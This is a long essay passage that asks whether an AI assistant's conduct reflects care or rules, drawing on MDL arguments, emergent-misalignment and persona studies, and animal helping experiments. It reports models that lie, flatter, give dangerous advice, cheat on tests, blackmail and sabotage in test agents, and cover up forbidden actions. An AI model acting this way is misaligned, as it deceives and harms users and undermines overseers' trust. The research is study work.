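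Agrawal and colleagues closed the gap by adding principles to the 22-parameter model. The model sometimes predicted that people would save a dog crossing legally rather than a person crossing illegally, because the penalties for illegal crossing and swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a human and a dog, but most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that humans come before animals, and then had to make an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they chose other people over dogs. Later rounds added principles for combinations of two and three features. The best description that a person could read was a set of values plus a growing list of special cases.

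These results describe the choices people make, which include valuing criminals less, and nobody would want the charity's assistant to do that. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues, against Kim and colleagues, that a good model of how people decide doesn't identify which decisions are ethical. The choices are also easier to compress because every dilemma on the website uses the same characters and a few facts about the road, whereas tenants' messages aren't limited to a fixed list.

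### Turning preferences into principles

Written answers are closer to the assistant's work. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one, and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those choices. A model proposed reasons for individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". A program grouped similar reasons, tested one from each group, and kept those that predicted the most choices correctly.

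In one test, Findeis and colleagues drew up lists of principles from 65 pairs of answers and applied them to 65 other pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reproduced people's choices about as well when told only to pick the "best" answer as when it followed a list. This is fairly good evidence for the idea of a pointer, since one word could replace several principles. The model's earlier training probably included similar preferences, though, so "best" may have pointed to what raters like. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which raters sometimes favoured an assertive or grammatical answer over a true one.

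When all the judgments were reversed, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, the instruction to choose the best answer matched only 27% of them, while a list of principles matched 66%. Principles are most useful when the conduct they describe differs from a concept the reader already has.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three collections of preferences with six language models. With lists of 30 principles, the models predicted 64.5% of new choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting weak principles raised this to 65.5%. At one bit per character, 30 principles as short as the one about politeness take nearly 900 bits. A prediction that is right 65% of the time saves only about 0.07 bits per choice, so the list would save more bits than it takes up only after about 14,000 choices.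 With far fewer choices, the list is already a compact summary for a human reader, but it does not yet compress the data in the MDL sense.

The lists are also incomplete. Clifford and colleagues had each principle vote for one answer in a pair and let the majority decide. The majority vote matched a language model's reading of the same list only 73% of the time, because the list did not specify how to weigh the principles against one another. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for the same model asked repeatedly. Much of the information needed to apply a short list is therefore in the model that reads it, and that information should count toward the length of the rule-set hypothesis unless the care hypothesis can use the same model without counting it.

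A theorem in the same paper helps show when weighing considerations takes less information to specify than listing rules. Suppose 31 principles each count as a yes or no vote, and the majority wins. A branching set of if-then rules that always gives the same result needs at least 2^15, or 32,768, endpoints. If the highest-ranked relevant principle decides instead, 63 endpoints are enough. The difference disappears if the rules can include counting, because "count the votes" is a very short instruction. If they can't, the theorem proves what the worked example only suggested about weighing many considerations at once.

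### Promises, honesty and prohibitions

The Moral Machine model predicted people's judgments better once it included duties as well as the value of those saved. A good adviser may have duties too. Suppose the charity's assistant never lies, and that in 30 of the 1,024 situations a comforting lie would do the tenant more good. Those 30 replies are then among the roughly 51 exceptions to the care hypothesis. Adding the clause "but never lie" might take 25 bits, and it would reduce the bits needed to list the exceptions from 374 to about 182. The shortest description would then be "do what is best for the tenant, but never lie".

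That description is partly a rule. If the assistant also keeps every promise and never reveals one tenant's address to another, the description may need a separate clause for each duty. The motive then begins to look like a list of rules, with welfare as only the default.

Defenders of care can answer that welfare explains the duties. For example, a tenant who catches the assistant in one lie may not believe it when it gives him the emergency number. If the objective covers a long enough period and everyone who relies on the assistant, many of the 30 exceptions disappear without an extra clause. Utilitarians distinguish between the standard that makes an action right and the guides people should use to make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" defines success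 but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. An agent motivated by welfare might therefore follow simple rules most of the time.

Adding facts to a case can help show whether a duty depends on welfare. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, gives an example in which we hear that someone broke a promise and judge that it was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then change back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Concern for welfare predicts both changes, whereas a flat rule against breaking promises would give the same verdict each time.

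Other cases point the opposite way. A tenant with days to live asks whether the garden she planted at her old flat is still there. It is now a car park. She would never discover a lie, and nobody else will hear the answer. If the assistant still won't lie, the effect on trust can't explain why. A hedonist would have to count the refusal as an exception to care. Someone who thinks that knowing the truth is good for a person could count it as care, since knowledge is on Frankena's list. This second theory of welfare takes more bits to state but leaves fewer exceptions, and only the total length of the theory and its exceptions matters. But a theorist who adds a new good to the list for every reply that doesn't fit ends up with a rule set that is only called a theory of welfare.

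### Whether anyone could write it down

Moral particularists doubt that any list of principles could capture good conduct, because the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. The humor of a remark is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the particularist view of principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. If particularists are right, no finite list of rules about ordinary facts matches what a perfectly good adviser would do. The same argument casts doubt on a written definition of welfare, because a visit from friends may be good for a tenant one day and bad for her the next.

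Generalists, who defend principles, reply that a reason can depend on context in a regular way. The principle about funny remarks might just need a finite list of exceptions. Jackson, Pettit and Smith offer a broader argument, which Tsu (2012) sets out and criticises in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. They could hardly do this unless the ordinary facts about right actions followed some pattern, even a complicated one of the form "A or B or C".

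Tsu collects several replies. Nobody has managed to state the pattern even for the word "game", though it should be short enough to state if finite minds can learn it. People may learn from typical examples instead, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. Or they may learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and when to set them aside. The philosopher John McDowell suggests that the actions a community calls pious might have nothing in common that an outsider could describe, even though people who share the community's way of life can easily judge new cases.

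Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to show only that a pattern exists, and any finite agent's conduct has a pattern with a finite description. If a network's weights fill a trillion bits, its conduct takes at most about a trillion bits to describe, given its inputs. But this doesn't help someone who needs the pattern to be short. McDowell's suggestion is more useful because it closely resembles a claim about conditional complexity. The pattern may be very long when described in terms of ordinary facts, but short for someone who already sees things as people do. In that case, a pointer would be the only short way to specify welfare, since rules about ordinary facts would be very long.

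His view also changes the worry about where the pointer leads. If competent users of the word "welfare" determine what it applies to, there may be nothing for an agent to track beyond what they would call welfare if they knew the relevant facts. The mould spray would still be a mistake, because the people who recommended it did not know what was in the safety report.

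## Whether language models learn broad dispositions or separate rules

If a pretrained model already has a concept of what is good for people, fine-tuning may only need to get the model to act on it. Training on a few hundred good replies about boilers should then also improve the assistant's replies about leases and debts. If fine-tuning instead adds a separate rule for each kind of message, only the replies about boilers should improve. Researchers can test which happens by fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of example and then asking it about something else. Most researchers have used examples of bad conduct, which is easy to recognise in unrelated answers.

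### Narrow training that spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on conversations in which users asked for help with Python programs. The assistant's replies contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they use "misaligned" for conduct that goes against what a model's developers and users want.

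Betley's group also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither had the same effect. The teaching examples are the more informative comparison, because a model could learn to write flawed code from them as well as from the original insecure code. The two sets differ in what they imply about the assistant, which hides flaws from a trusting user in the original set but does what the user asked in the teaching set.

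Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists these results and adds that the training data need not be harmful. When Betley's group trained models on an outdated classification of birds, the identity the models implicitly adopted shifted unexpectedly.

Description length may explain why narrow training can produce a broad disposition. If every training example is a harmful reply about code, then "be harmful" and "be harmful when the subject is code" fit the examples equally well, but the second needs an extra condition. A learner that favours short descriptions and already has a compact way to represent harmfulness will learn the first. By the same reasoning, training on good replies about boilers could produce an assistant that gives good replies on every subject.

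### Whether a narrower solution was within reach

The spread might still depend on the particular training method. A different learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step, might lead to a solution that fits the bad examples just as well without changing the model's other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for such a schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, some reset it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

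They looked for pairs of runs in which the run that fitted the training examples better also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such difference in behaviour was small, and it shrank as they asked more questions, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. In most of their experiments, which covered several models and datasets, behaviour on unrelated questions got worse as the model fitted the bad examples more closely.

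The search used one model and one dataset. It may have failed because all the runs reached the same solution, or because they reached different solutions that all spread. Zhang and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by its efficiency and stability. If stability means that a solution survives small changes in the weights, the finding agrees with the code that measures length by volume, because such solutions are short in that code.

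It is less clear that the models had learned a new disposition. Fine-tuning can also overwrite earlier training, so a model that starts giving bad advice may simply have lost some of its old restraint. Zhang and colleagues compiled the highest-voted and lowest-voted human answers to the same chemistry questions. Training on either set made models behave worse on unrelated questions, though the low-voted answers did more damage. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, so part of the effect was probably lost restraint. Since the questions were identical, the difference between the two sets must come from the answers.

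Where a model misbehaves after narrow training also depends a little on what it learned from its original text training. On the two larger sets of test questions, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated at about 0.3 on average with those of the same model before any assistant training.

### What the measurements capture

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a surface feature of the data can change the result. They prepared 6,000 questions about money, each with a good and a bad answer, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad answers, then good ones, then bad ones again. The first round of bad answers made the model misbehave on unrelated questions, as in earlier studies. Just 40 good examples then restored its behaviour, and the second round of bad answers did not undo this.

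Length explains much of the model's apparent recovery, but not the initial spread. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, bad advice could corrupt the repaired model again. This makes the recovery weaker evidence that the model had a sturdy good disposition that a few reminders could bring back. The danger for the charity is that its good examples all share some incidental feature, such as being long, and that the assistant's good conduct comes to depend on it.

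Most studies of emergent misalignment summarise a model's behaviour in a single number, the share of its answers to a few open questions that another model judges to be misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hostility to humanity. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, giving 104 combinations, and removed any test question on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls' behaviour barely changed.

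Their measure compares the rate of a behaviour before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always misbehaves in that way. If a model was deceptive in 60% of test cases before training and 77% afterwards, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

Fine-tuned models with the same overall score often misbehaved differently. Among 1,317 pairs with identical scores on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions across the eight models, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

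Models with equal scores had different profiles after narrow bad training. This suggests that such training affects several partly separate dispositions rather than always bringing out one harmful character. Each disposition seems to be broader than a rule about code but narrower than a general wish to do harm. The same could be true of good conduct. A charity's training might make its assistant more honest with tenants without making it more attentive to their health.

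The spread does not occur in every model. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, whose general abilities also declined, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, but Gemma's shift in deception alone was 0.425. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen's unusual architecture, so its stability may have little to do with its character. They trained each combination only once.

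### Broad conduct with a narrow trigger

Real training data mix good and bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

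Description length predicts part of this result. Suppose the condition "if the dish contains fish" takes 20 bits to state. When all the recipes are poisonous fish dishes, the condition saves nothing. When a fifth of the recipes are poisonous, a description without the condition needs about 0.72 bits per recipe to identify the poisonous ones. Adding the condition then shortens the total description once there are 28 recipes, and saves more than 2,000 bits for 3,000 recipes. A learner that favours short descriptions should learn the condition in this second case.

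But the model learned more than a rule about poisoning fish, since a narrow trigger made it give bad advice about money and boredom. Dubiński and colleagues call such patterns conditional personas. A disposition can therefore cover many kinds of action and still apply only in certain contexts.

They found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the usual open questions, once plainly and once with an instruction to fill in a template that resembled a Python program.

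| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, coding template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Similarly, later training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation removed a model's bad answers to plain questions, but some remained when the coding cue was present. The comparison with teaching examples is also less clear than it first looked, because GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code meant for teaching misbehaved broadly when the test questions contained cues from that training.

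These findings suggest that a year of ordinary messages may not be enough for a charity to judge its assistant. The assistant might treat tenants well when they write in their own words but behave quite differently when a message has the format of a forgotten batch of training data. The care hypothesis would then be true of the assistant only in some contexts.

### What decides whether a behaviour stays put

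Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, begin with a mishap at OpenAI, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures when its chatbot was playing a "nerdy" persona. The habit spread to other personas until the chatbot was mentioning goblins in conversations where they made no sense. Zhao and colleagues propose that a language model has one default persona, which influences all the others. New behaviour should therefore spread if it is trained in a context that calls up something close to the default, but stay within the trained persona if that persona is very different.

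They tested this on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 15 system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) and four behaviours. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on programming tests. Training every combination gave 120 models. They defined the narrowness of a learned behaviour as

its rate under the training prompt − its average rate under the other prompts.

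If a model mentions goblins in every answer under the training prompt and in 40% of answers elsewhere, the narrowness is 60 points.

To locate a persona, the researchers gave the model a prompt and averaged its subsequent internal activity over 10,000 web texts. The distance between this average and the one for the default prompt, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted how narrow the learned behaviour would be, with a correlation of 0.72 in the Qwen model and 0.59 in the Llama model. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

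An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that closeness to the default is a cause of the spread. They first trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond as it would by default, which removed most of the prompt's distance from the default. They then trained the model to flatter users under that prompt. The narrowness of the flattery was 5.6 points, compared with 26 without the first step. Narrowness also fell from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so distance from the default isn't the whole explanation.

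A study by Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varies the subject of the conversation instead of the prompt. It defines a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that one can describe briefly in ordinary language, which is close to Dennett's idea of a real pattern. The researchers trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. If p is the rate on the trained subject and q the rate on another, the two approximately satisfy

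Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The slope β determines how quickly bad advice on the second subject grows as the model learns to give it on the first.

When the five models were trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the amounts of unsafe advice they gave on the two subjects fell near a single line, which accounted for 97% of the variation. Training for longer, changing the step size or penalising large weights mostly moved a model along this line, so it gave less unsafe advice about home repairs only if it also gave less about medicine. This fits the failure of Zhang and colleagues' search, which also changed only the schedule.

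The slope did depend on which layers were trained. It was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose both lines pass through a point where 50% of the medical answers and 30% of the repair answers are unsafe. If unsafe medical answers rise to 84%, unsafe repair answers rise to about 54% on the steeper line and 44% on the shallower one. Narrower solutions therefore exist, at least to a degree, but ordinary training of the whole network doesn't tend to find them.

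Sycophancy, by contrast, generalised across subjects. Models that learned to flatter people about legal questions flattered them about money, security and sport at nearly the same rate, whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Teaching good conduct

Some of the earliest evidence about good conduct comes from *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, in which Kundu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on feedback from an AI model that judged replies by a single principle, close to "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and expressed no interest in power, although the principle didn't mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. These models are now several generations old, and a chatbot's statement that it doesn't want power is weak evidence about its motives. But the experiment did show that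 a short principle could achieve much of what a long list does.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 argues for judgment partly on similar grounds. Judgment draws on what a model already understands about good conduct, while a new rule may not. Rigid rules may also generalise badly. Suppose a model learns to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when that does not serve the person. The constitution warns that the model could conclude that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first, and act that way in other situations. As in the insecure-code result, the danger lies in what a narrow habit implies about the assistant, even though the training here is well meant. The constitution also grants that rules are harder to talk a model out of, and it keeps firm ones for a few very high-stakes cases.

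Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on good actions with training on the reasons for them. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as an agent in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an employee, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers then added different kinds of training, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

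| Added training | Amount | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first attempt, which trained the model on examples of an assistant declining almost exactly the temptations in the tests, achieved little, even though these examples should have been the easiest to learn from. Adding reasons helped far more. Training the model to advise users facing dilemmas worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the tests, where the model itself faces the dilemma and must act. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit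 of its behaviour.

Description length is again one plausible explanation. A bare refusal fits many hypotheses, including "refuse in stories about company email". A refusal that cites privacy, honesty and the harm to the employee takes many more bits to predict, and a model can save most of those bits only by representing these considerations, which it can then use in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. The quality of the examples mattered greatly. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match the constitution, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

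They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few of which resembled the tests. In the best case, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. So what a model learns from examples of good conduct depends partly on what it had already learned about its own character.

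OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. A model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved worse in settings that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests with conversations and agents, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. Anthropic used different documents and tests, so both results can be right, but together they suggest that training a model on documents about good character is not always enough to make it behave well.

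Even Kutasov and colleagues' evidence contains signs of narrow learning. They think Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent largely because nearly all its training in good conduct consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good conduct didn't carry over once the model could use tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped it carry over, even though the model never needed the tools. Sonnet 4 also behaved better in one test when the fictional AI was named Claude than when it had another name. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, part of its good conduct belonged to a local persona.

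Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues selected their most successful methods for publication, whereas Lindsey describes how such efforts usually turn out, so the fall from 22% to 1% should not be taken as typical.

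### What a broad disposition might be

Narrow training often changes a model's conduct on subjects the training didn't cover, which is the most useful finding for the dispute between care and rules. In a pretrained model, a disposition shared across subjects is often easier to learn than a rule confined to one. That makes the care hypothesis more plausible than it would be if training affected only the subjects it covered, but it also makes rival dispositions, such as approval-seeking, more plausible. Mukherjee and colleagues studied two personas, and sycophancy, which is close to what an approval-seeking assistant would show, spread more completely than the other. If the breadth of an assistant's good conduct is evidence of care, the evidence for approval-seeking is at least as strong.

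The disposition that Kutasov and colleagues taught can also be described in several ways. The model may have learned to protect people's welfare, to do what the constitution would endorse, or to play a well-behaved character called Claude. The importance of the rewriting step fits the second description, and the effect of the name fits the third. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. One printed example of the trained model's reasoning mentions that blackmail could destroy an employee's marriage, but more of it is about integrity, legitimate process and what sort of AI deserves trust.

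A defender of care can reply that a persona may be caring, since it could supply an objective that tracks welfare if it kept guiding the model's behavior across contexts. But these experiments vary the topic, format or prompt of a conversation and check whether the model still behaves well by a fixed standard, without testing whether its conduct adapts when what would be good for the person changes.

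The charity could fine-tune its assistant only on replies about boilers, and then tell it about a change in the law that makes the usual advice about ending a lease costly for tenants. An assistant that had only learned to sound conscientious might give the old advice in a kind and careful tone, while one that tracked tenants' welfare would give new advice. To also rule out an assistant that seeks approval, the test would need a cost that tenants would never trace back to the assistant.

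## How the same dispute has been tested in animals and children

Psychologists who study animals have long faced the charity's problem, and they can't ask their subjects for reasons. Much of their argument concerns an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room with two pieces of food. Both could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant animal. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece. They may have understood what their rival could see, which psychologists call mindreading, or they may have followed a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant animal is facing", which is called behaviour reading.

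### Counting links

In 1996 the psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed comparing the two explanations with a method from older research on thirst. A rat drinks more if it has gone without water, eaten dry food or had an injection of salt solution. Each of these also makes the rat press a lever for water more often and tolerate more quinine, which is bitter, in its drink. Linking each of the three causes directly to each of the three responses takes nine links. If all three causes instead raise a single state, thirst, and thirst produces all three responses, six links are enough. Psychologists call a state that connects causes to responses in this way an intervening variable.

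Linking each of m cues directly to each of n responses takes m × n links, but linking them all through one inner state takes only m + n. With ten facts about a tenant and four possible actions, that means 40 direct links, or 14 links through an estimate of the tenant's welfare. Whiten argued that an ape is reading minds in a useful sense if it treats many different cues as signs of one mental state and uses that state to guide many different actions.

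An inner state saves links only when there are several cues and several responses. With two of each, it needs four links, the same as direct connections, and with one of each it needs two links instead of one. *Snipping or Editing?*, which discusses Elliott Sober's analysis of the chimpanzee debate, describes how sceptics used parsimony to support the opposite conclusion. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk pointed out that a mindreading chimpanzee needs rules about behaviour anyway, because it has to judge what a rival sees from the rival's position and gaze. If those rules already predict what the rival will do, the mental state is unnecessary and can be left out of the explanation. Sober calls this reasoning the razor of silence.

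An older principle also supports the sceptics. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. He had watched his dog Tony learn by accident, over several weeks, to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. To anyone who saw only the finished performance, it looked like insight. Morgan's canon, as this advice is known, can favour the longer explanation, because it puts a large collection of learned habits ahead of a single act of understanding. Morgan knew this, and denied that an explanation's simplicity was a test of its truth. He thought the simplest account of animals would often be that they reason as people do.

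Whiten's count therefore measures the number of connections, while Morgan's canon concerns the sophistication of what they connect. Neither is evidence about a particular chimpanzee until someone works out how its behavior would differ under each explanation.

### When one inner state makes a different prediction

Sober found such a difference in how an animal's responses vary together. Suppose that a cue puts the animal into an inner state with probability q, and that each of two responses has probability a in that state and b outside it. Then

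P(both responses) − P(first) × P(second) = q(1 − q)(a − b)².

If the cue instead acts on each response through its own link, and nothing else connects the responses, the difference is zero. For example, if q is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, each response occurs in half of trials under either structure. The two responses occur together in 25% of trials with separate links but in 41% with a shared state, because a misjudgment of the situation then affects both. Each trial favours the true structure by about 0.32 bits on average, so about 30 trials would produce odds of roughly a thousand to one.

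A researcher could apply this to chimpanzees by finding two tasks that both depend on what a rival sees and checking whether success in one goes with success in the other. The researcher would have to rule out other causes that make responses rise and fall together, such as hunger or general alertness.

Under the formula, the test fails if the cue always produces the inner state, because q is then 1 and the difference disappears. The charity's three programs that gave identical replies are an example, since none of them ever varied. An observer would learn nothing from correlations there and would have to change something inside the programs or in the tenants' circumstances.

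### What the inner state represents

Even a clear correlation would not show what the shared state is about. Derek Penn and Povinelli argued in 2007 that an animal that reads only behaviour could also have an intervening variable. It might group many postures and positions under one abstract category, such as "has a clear line to the food", and use that category in many actions without any idea of seeing. The psychologist Josep Call (2001) had drawn a related distinction between animals that attach responses to particular cues and animals that extract general relations and can predict others' behaviour in new situations. He argued that chimpanzees fit the second description better. But Andrews (2005) observes that these two accounts differ only in whether the animal uses abstract concepts to organise behaviour. Those concepts could be categories of behaviour.

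The objection applies to almost any proposed mental variable. *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* discusses "registration", a simple belief-like state that some philosophers think infants and apes can track. One commentator replies that an animal could track registration through combinations of behaviour and circumstances, so calling it an intervening variable doesn't help.

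Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, thinks that sceptics hold their alternatives to too low a standard, because the positive results support mindreading but not the alternatives offered to explain them. This is a fair complaint against a behaviour rule invented for each new experiment. It has less force against an abstract category that would have predicted the same results, since that hypothesis then deserves as much credit for them as mindreading does.

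Cecilia Heyes suggested a better test in 1998, in which animals would learn how an object affects vision only from their own experience. Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) used this idea with 18-month-old children. Some wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore one that looked the same but was easy to see through. All the children then saw a puppet hide a toy while an adult watched, and take it away while she wore the blindfold. Children who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards where she would wrongly expect the toy to be, and the other children did not. Both groups saw the same adult do the same things, so a rule about her visible behaviour would predict no difference between them. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues found a similar result in 2019 with great apes and a trick barrier.

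These results are among the best evidence for an inner state that represents seeing. However, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) note in *Animal empathy reconsidered* a major debate about whether tests that rely on infants' spontaneous reactions replicate. A determined sceptic could also say that the children learned "people with that thing on can't follow what happens", although this comes close to knowing that they can't see.

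### Rats that free their cagemates

The disagreement about helping is closer to the charity's. In *Helping a cagemate in need* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011), a rat roamed an arena with its cagemate trapped in a clear tube in the middle. The free rat could open the tube by tipping over a heavy door. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do so reliably, usually after about a week. Only 5 of 40 did in control conditions, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat, or where the cagemate was loose behind a screen.

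In a second arrangement, the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena, so the rats could not meet afterwards. The nine rats in this test kept opening the door for a cagemate but eventually stopped opening an empty tube. In a third arrangement, one tube held the cagemate and another held five chocolate chips. Free rats opened both tubes equally quickly, and left some of the chocolate for the other rat in about half the trials.

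Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues argued that the most parsimonious explanation of these results is that the free rat acts to relieve distress, which could be its own or its cagemate's. The care hypothesis requires showing that the rat acts for its cagemate's sake, but a rat that only wants to stop feeling upset would also open the door. Psychologists studying human altruism had to give participants an easy way to escape in order to tell such motives apart. The rat researchers did find some evidence against one version of the selfish motive. Their recordings contained alarm calls only about 15% of the time, so the free rats were probably not opening the door just to stop the noise.

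### Ants in nylon snares

In *Pro-sociality without empathy*, Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues (2012) answered by comparing the rats with ants. They distinguished empathy, the capacity to recognise and share another's feelings, from pro-sociality, the tendency to act in ways that benefit others. According to the University of Oxford's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'*, they concluded that neither the rat study nor the ant study was rigorous enough to tell the two apart.

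The ant study is *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, by Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009). They tied a victim to a piece of filter paper with nylon thread, half buried it in sand, and put five ants from one colony beside it for seven minutes. The victim was an active nestmate, a nestmate made motionless by cold, an ant from another colony, an ant of another species or a cricket larva. A sixth condition used an empty snare. Each condition had nine tests.

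Rescue occurred in all nine tests with an active nestmate and in none of the other 45. The rescuers dug and carried away sand, pulled the victim's legs but never its delicate antennae, and bit the nylon thread. Active strangers got threats and bites, and the chilled nestmates got no reaction.

A list of fixed reactions could explain much of this. Nowbahari and colleagues infer that rescue depends on a chemical signal from the victim, with a component unique to each colony. Such a signal could trigger digging and pulling, but they find it hard to see how it could guide an ant's bites to the thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a 2024 study of red wood ants, supports their claim about precision, citing many experiments in which rescuers seem to identify exactly what is holding the victim.

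The ants' behaviour suggests that counting links can be a misleading test for a caring motive. One distress signal produces four kinds of rescue, so an account with a shared "rescue" state would be compact and predict that the four occur together. But that state might respond only to the signal. The ants ignored a chilled nestmate in a snare, though it was at least as helpless as an active one. They may have taken it for dead or not noticed it, but an agent that tracked welfare and could detect the snare would have had some reason to investigate.

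*O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a 2021 review of ant rescue, notes that Ben-Ami Bartal's rats dug at and bit the tube much as rescuing ants do. The rats also had to learn how to open its door, which is evidence against a fixed reaction but doesn't show what they were learning to achieve.

### Company or relief

Researchers have tested a wish for company more than any other rival simple motive. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) noticed that every rat in the separated test had first learned to open the door when doing so led to a meeting, so they reversed the order. Rats that began with separation opened the door less and less often, and became quick only when contact followed. After that, they kept opening it for 27 sessions without contact. An old expectation of company could therefore explain why the original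 rats persisted, but it would have to be specific to trapped rats, since those rats gave up on empty tubes.

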